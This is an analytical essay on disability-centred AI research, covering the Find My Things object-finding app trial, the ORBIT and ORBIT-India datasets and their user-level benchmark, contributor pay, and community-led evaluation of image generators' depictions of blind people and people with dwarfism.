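Fifteen blind or low-vision people tried the app at home, first on set tasks and then freely for a week. They taught it 58 objects, including keys, pliers, a Braille stylus and two guide dogs. The app helped in 71 of 86 searches, a reported success rate of 83%. But the team had excluded 30 other searches because of technical errors, such as a failed start or a covered camera. If the app helped in none of those, the rate for all 116 searches is 61%, which is closer to what a user would experience. When the object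 was in view and in range, the app located it correctly 72.4% of the time. Nobody measured how long the same searches would have taken by touch.

### Who does the teaching?

Massiceti presents personalisation as a matter of control. They told the Microsoft Research panel that generative models tend to give generic answers, and said they hoped for systems that give users "much more control, much more agency" over how a model works for them. They think this matters most for marginalised people.

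One could reply that this makes the people the model failed do the work of repairing it. An app can name a sighted person's kettle straight away, but a blind person has to film their Braille display four times before the app can recognise it. Morrison and colleagues consider this objection and conclude that the effort was "not prohibitive". Teaching an object took 2.4 minutes on average, falling to about one minute after three or four objects, and all 15 participants agreed that they had learned quickly. But the participants were volunteers who used smartphones regularly, about a third of them often tested technology for a charity, and three had helped to design the app. One week of free use was also too short to tell whether people keep teaching it new things.

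The answer depends on the object. No training set will contain your partner's sunglasses, so someone in the household has to show them to the app, and sighted people would have to do the same. This is what Massiceti means by personalisation, and the complaint about unfair work has little force against it. A Victor Reader Stream is different, because every unit looks much the same. If a thousand users each spend 2.4 minutes teaching an app to recognise one, they spend 40 hours on a job that the developer could have done once with a few good examples. Massiceti and colleagues say that the model's developer, the app's developer or the user could adapt the model, but they don't say who should. For mass-produced assistive devices, it should be one of the developers. The team also suggests collecting pictures from manufacturers' websites, which would put these devices in the training data from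 the start.

Users who are willing to teach the app may still not get what they want. In an earlier study that Morrison and colleagues cite, blind people especially wanted to tell apart things that feel alike, such as bottles of shampoo. Find My Things is bad at this. In early tests its model confused similar objects with very high confidence, so the app steers people towards teaching it things that look different, like keys and a wallet.

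## Collecting data and defining success with disabled people

Developers who want to build a recogniser like Find My Things need videos that blind people have taken of their own belongings. Before 2021, the closest thing was a set of pictures of 19 objects, taken by one blind person and one sighted person. Massiceti, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021), in *ORBIT*, released the first large collection, with 3,822 phone videos of 486 objects. (In fact 77 people filmed them. The figure of 67 comes from merging contributors who filmed only one object.)

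### Scoring a model user by user

ORBIT has two kinds of video. The 2,996 "clean" videos show an object by itself, and the 826 "clutter" videos show it among other things, such as keys on a bed with towels and a book. The team built its benchmark around one person at a time:

1. A model trains on the videos of 44 users. The team keeps 17 others for the test, so the model has never seen their belongings.
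2. For each test user, the model receives clean videos of that person's own objects, at least five of them, and adapts to them.
3. The model then names the object in every frame of the person's clutter videos, choosing only among that person's objects.
4. The main score is the share of correct frames in each video, averaged over all the test videos.

Four well-known few-shot methods scored between 50% and 54%. A perfect model would score about 95%, because the object is out of view in the remaining frames. By comparison, Microsoft's *Announcing the ORBIT dataset* reports best accuracies of over 90% and 99% on two older few-shot benchmarks.

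When the team trained the same four methods on an older collection of mostly tidy images instead of ORBIT, their accuracy on blind users' clean videos was 6 to 28 points lower. This is good evidence that collecting data from blind people improves accuracy. But ORBIT's training videos resemble its test videos in other ways too (both are phone videos of household things), so the benefit may not come entirely from blind people having filmed them.

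Results varied a lot between people, and for some test users one method identified the object correctly in only about 25% of frames. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time for someone with five objects, so the recogniser would be nearly useless to them. Part of the variation is probably due to how many objects each person filmed, since choosing among twelve is harder than choosing among five.

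The benchmark's main score can hide these users. If user u has n videos and an average accuracy of a, the score is

Σ nᵤaᵤ ÷ Σ nᵤ

Suppose one user has 30 test videos and 60% accuracy, and another has 5 videos and 25% accuracy. The pooled score is 55%, but the average of the two users' scores is 42.5%. The number of clutter videos per person varies about this much in ORBIT. The team does publish a chart of individual users, and asks later researchers to reduce the differences between users as well as raise the score.

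### What "disability-first" changed

*Disability-first Dataset Creation* (Theodorou, Massiceti and colleagues, 2021) describes how the team collected the videos. The paper uses "disability-first" to mean designing a dataset to serve disabled people from the start, instead of adapting a mainstream one later.

The team asked for videos because a blind person is more likely to catch an object somewhere in a video than in a single photograph. They built an iPhone app that worked with a screen reader and gave cues by sound and vibration. Contributors kept one hand beside the object as a reference point for aiming the phone. The team accepted blurred and badly framed videos as long as the object was visible at some point, since a working app would have to cope with the same flaws.

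The first round was still too demanding. Contributors had to film ten objects eight times each, following long instructions. The team hoped for 100 contributors and got 48. Only two of them finished all ten objects, and 17 did not finish any.

The team then used a recognition model to find out which of these demands were worth making. Six training videos per object gave no better accuracy than four. Accuracy was 27% on test videos in which people swept the phone across a scene, largely because the object was often out of shot, and 46% on those in which they drew the phone back from the object. Training on at most five objects per person lowered accuracy by 5 points, which the team accepted to halve the work. In the second round, the team asked for five objects and seven videos of each, and gave simpler instructions. This round attracted 52 people against a goal of 125, but most of them finished.

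This is a good way to treat contributors, and it gave researchers better data. But researchers still chose the task and how to score it, so contributors didn't control the test.

### ORBIT-India

ORBIT's contributors lived mainly in the UK and Canada. *The ORBIT India Dataset* (Gesu India, Grayson and colleagues, 2026), which Massiceti co-wrote, applied the method in India. Between July and December 2023, 12 blind or low-vision people filmed 76 objects, producing 105,243 images.

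The team had to move the app to Android, which over 90% of Indian smartphone users have. The phones' cameras were often worse, and the app could not switch on the flash automatically in the dark, so the team added a low-light warning. They provided instructions in Hindi and English, with local examples, and held weekend "Datathons" where contributors filmed together over an audio call. Half the contributors reported that their phones overheated or lost charge quickly.

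The videos show things that a British dataset would probably miss, such as steel drinking glasses, bangles and hair oil. One man filmed a belan, a rolling pin, because he thought an app would call it a stick. But only four of the 76 objects (three canes and a talking watch) are specifically for blind people, so the dataset adds little data on disability objects.

Private information appeared in 3.8% of the images, and the team blurred it by hand in 68 videos. One researcher spent 300 hours inspecting and labelling the material. Contributors disagreed about what was private. One was proud of their trophies and knowingly submitted footage of them that showed their full name and workplace address, while another avoided filming keys in case a key number was visible. The team concludes that software could help check for private information but that people should still make some of the decisions.

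The main lesson from ORBIT-India is that its data came from a narrow group of people. Only one contributor used the app in Hindi. Eleven lived in large cities, nine were men, ten had degrees and the oldest was 37. Seven people supplied 70 of the 76 objects. So a model could do well on ORBIT-India and still fail an older woman in a village. Gesu India and colleagues recommend shared devices, uploads over Bluetooth, more regional languages, and recruitment through local organisations.

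The collection method worked in India to the extent that 68 of the 76 objects have enough videos for few-shot training. But the team didn't train or test a model on the videos, so it is unknown whether they would make a recogniser work better in Indian homes. As a next step, the team suggests testing how well a model trained on ORBIT adapts to the Indian videos.

### Paying for data

At the Microsoft Research panel in June 2024, Massiceti named fair data collection as an open question. They said that marginalised communities had often been exploited, and that researchers needed fair ways to involve them and to compensate them as companies train and deploy models on their data. The ORBIT projects tried several kinds of reward:

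| Collection | Videos requested | Reward | Contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORBIT, mid-2020 | 80 | £50 voucher | 48 |
| ORBIT, late 2020 | 35 | £25 to a charity | 21 |
| ORBIT, January 2021 | 35 | Equivalent of £25, paid to the contributor | 31 |
| ORBIT-India, 2023 | 80 | 500 rupees (about £5), or six months' use of the app's finding feature | 12 |

Some people complained about the charity donations because they wanted the money themselves. More people took part in the next round, when a charity paid them directly, but that charity also recruited them and gave technical help, so the payments may not be why participation rose.

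ORBIT-India offered contributors 500 rupees, a tenth of the original reward for the same number of videos. They spent 3.5 hours on average, which makes about 140 rupees (£1.40) an hour. An optional feedback interview paid 300 rupees for an hour or less, at least twice that rate. The paper puts India's median household income at about 500,000 rupees a year, so 500 rupees is a little over a third of a day's income, which is modest by local standards but not absurd. The other reward, access to the finding feature, seems to have been worth less. Three contributors had access, and the two of them who gave interviews had not used it.

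A higher hourly rate would not fully answer Massiceti's question. The team released the dataset openly, as it had told contributors it would, so that companies and researchers could use it. A company can therefore build a profitable product on the videos and owe the 12 people nothing. Charging for the data would deter some of the developers the team most wants to reach, and none of these papers resolves that conflict.

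### Who decides what a good picture is

When an image generator draws a blind person, the result isn't simply right or wrong, as it is when a recogniser identifies a set of keys, so someone has to decide what counts as a good result. Thieme, Marques and colleagues (2026), in *Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation*, gave that decision to three organisations. One represents people with vision impairments in Kenya, one people of short stature in Kenya, and one people with dwarfism in the United States. Massiceti is a co-author.

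A project lead from each organisation worked on the study three days a week for three months. The lead began with about ten photographs that represented the community well, then developed themes and consulted members. The lead then had to collect about 400 images and explain why each was a good picture. The organisations also set rules for consent. The Kenyan group for vision impairment excluded pictures that showed strangers, and the American group avoided asking guardians for consent by having adults donate their own childhood photographs.

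GPT-4o turned these explanations into prompts, and the team gave 100 prompts per community to three image generators. Each project lead then rated about 300 of the resulting pictures from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good).

One picture showed a person of short stature at a blackboard, with a stepping stool. The Kenyan project lead liked the blackboard but said the person looked like a child in uniform. She also said someone could easily fall off the stool, unlike the ones her community uses, which fold up and have a second step. An outsider checking whether the picture contained a stool would have approved the picture.

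This example is stronger support for letting users shape the tests than Massiceti's own example about material words, because the knowledge came from a member of the community and not from experienced researchers. But once that person has explained it, a developer can write it down as a rule. The example therefore shows that somebody has to ask the community, and perhaps keep asking, but it doesn't show that community members must rate every picture.

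People within a community also disagree. At a workshop in Nairobi, 16 people with vision impairments, all from the city, discussed whether to include pictures of rural life. Some feared that such pictures would reinforce stereotypes, but they also saw that leaving them out would exclude rural members. The project lead proposed consulting those members before deciding. The organisation had assumed that blind people didn't farm, but on later visits he met many blind farmers and added farming as a theme. If the workshop had decided by vote, the community's definition of a good picture might have left out the farmers.

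### Can software do the judging?

Developers can't ask a community to rate every new picture, so they use automatic metrics. CLIPScore, one of the best known, uses CLIP to measure how closely a picture matches its prompt. Thieme and colleagues write that such metrics "often penalize authentic depictions" of assistive devices and reward inaccurate ones, such as a Braille display drawn as paper.

They did not test this claim themselves. They cite a 2025 position paper on image generators by Johnson and colleagues, which draws on two community case studies. Massiceti also co-wrote that paper, so it is not independent support. Case studies can show that a metric fails, but they are a weak basis for saying "often". The claim is still plausible, because CLIP recognises disability objects poorly and a score that depends on it will probably be unreliable for pictures of them.

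That is a reason to repair the metrics, not necessarily to abandon them. *Updating CLIP to Prefer Descriptions Over Captions* (2024) reports that further training of CLIP brought CLIPScore closer to blind and low-vision people's judgements of image descriptions. In *CuRe* (2025), Rege, Nie and colleagues built new scorers for pictures of cultural artefacts, which agreed much better with human judgements. Neither result is about pictures of assistive devices, but both relied on human judgements to check the scores. Thieme and colleagues want to use their ratings in the same way for disability, training "evaluator models" that would predict a community's opinion of a new picture.

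Those evaluators are still only planned, and the ratings have weaknesses as training data. One person rated the pictures for each organisation, though the organisations have from about 600 to more than 7,500 members, and nobody knows how far a second member would have agreed. The samples are also small, with about five pictures from each generator for each sub-theme, such as blind teachers. If ratings typically vary by one point, the standard error of an average over five pictures is about 0.45 points, so only large differences between generators would show.

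A single rating, like an aggregate score, hides differences between strengths and weaknesses. The blackboard picture was good in one respect and bad in two others, but its rating doesn't show which. *The Case for 'Thick Evaluations' of Cultural Representation in AI* (2025), based on workshops in South Asia, argues for evaluations that capture how people interpret pictures of their own culture. Thieme and colleagues allowed comments but made them optional, because explaining 300 ratings is a lot of work.

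The team also removed clearly offensive pictures before the rating, including ones that made adults with dwarfism look like infants. This spared the project leads some distress, but it means the ratings don't measure how often a generator produces the worst pictures. An evaluator trained on the ratings would also have few examples of the pictures it most needs to catch. The team could reduce both problems by counting the rejected pictures and adding them to the training data with the lowest rating.

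Community judgement can also contain stereotypes. Mack, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Interface Support for Evaluating Disability Bias in AI-Generated Images*, found that their participants wanted the people in pictures to "look" disabled, which sometimes reinforced stereotypes. This is difficult for developers because a picture of a blind person without a cane may be realistic, but viewers may not recognise that the person is blind.

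### No test can cover everyone

A sceptic could say that this approach has no natural end, because there are many disabilities, and people with the same one differ by country, age and wealth. The American project lead counted about 400 types of dwarfism, so a library of 400 images could include only about one picture of each.

Thieme and colleagues answer by working with "bounded communities", their term for the members of a particular organisation. They don't claim to represent disabled people in general, or even everyone with dwarfism. The two dwarfism organisations chose different names for their members and different priorities, with education prominent in Kenya and family and celebration in the United States. A test for one organisation can therefore be useful even if it isn't valid for the other.

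Bennett, Kane and Harrington (2025) used a different method to study image generators in *Toward Community-Led Evaluations*. They recruited 21 people with a range of disabilities and health conditions, who wrote and edited their own prompts. This covers more kinds of disability and is closer to everyday use, but 21 people can't represent each condition in depth. The two methods could be combined, with a broad study to find problems and a community library to examine the serious ones.

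Microsoft had already done a rough version of the first step. Before Thieme's study, two disability experts reviewed pictures from 662 prompts across ten types of disability. They found that the generator was especially bad at depicting people with dwarfism and people who are blind or have low vision, which is partly why the researchers chose those communities. Testing the worst failures first is a sensible response to the sceptic, because an incomplete set of tests can still find faults that developers can fix. But this approach lets the company decide which communities come next, and people who belong to no organisation have no obvious way to take part.
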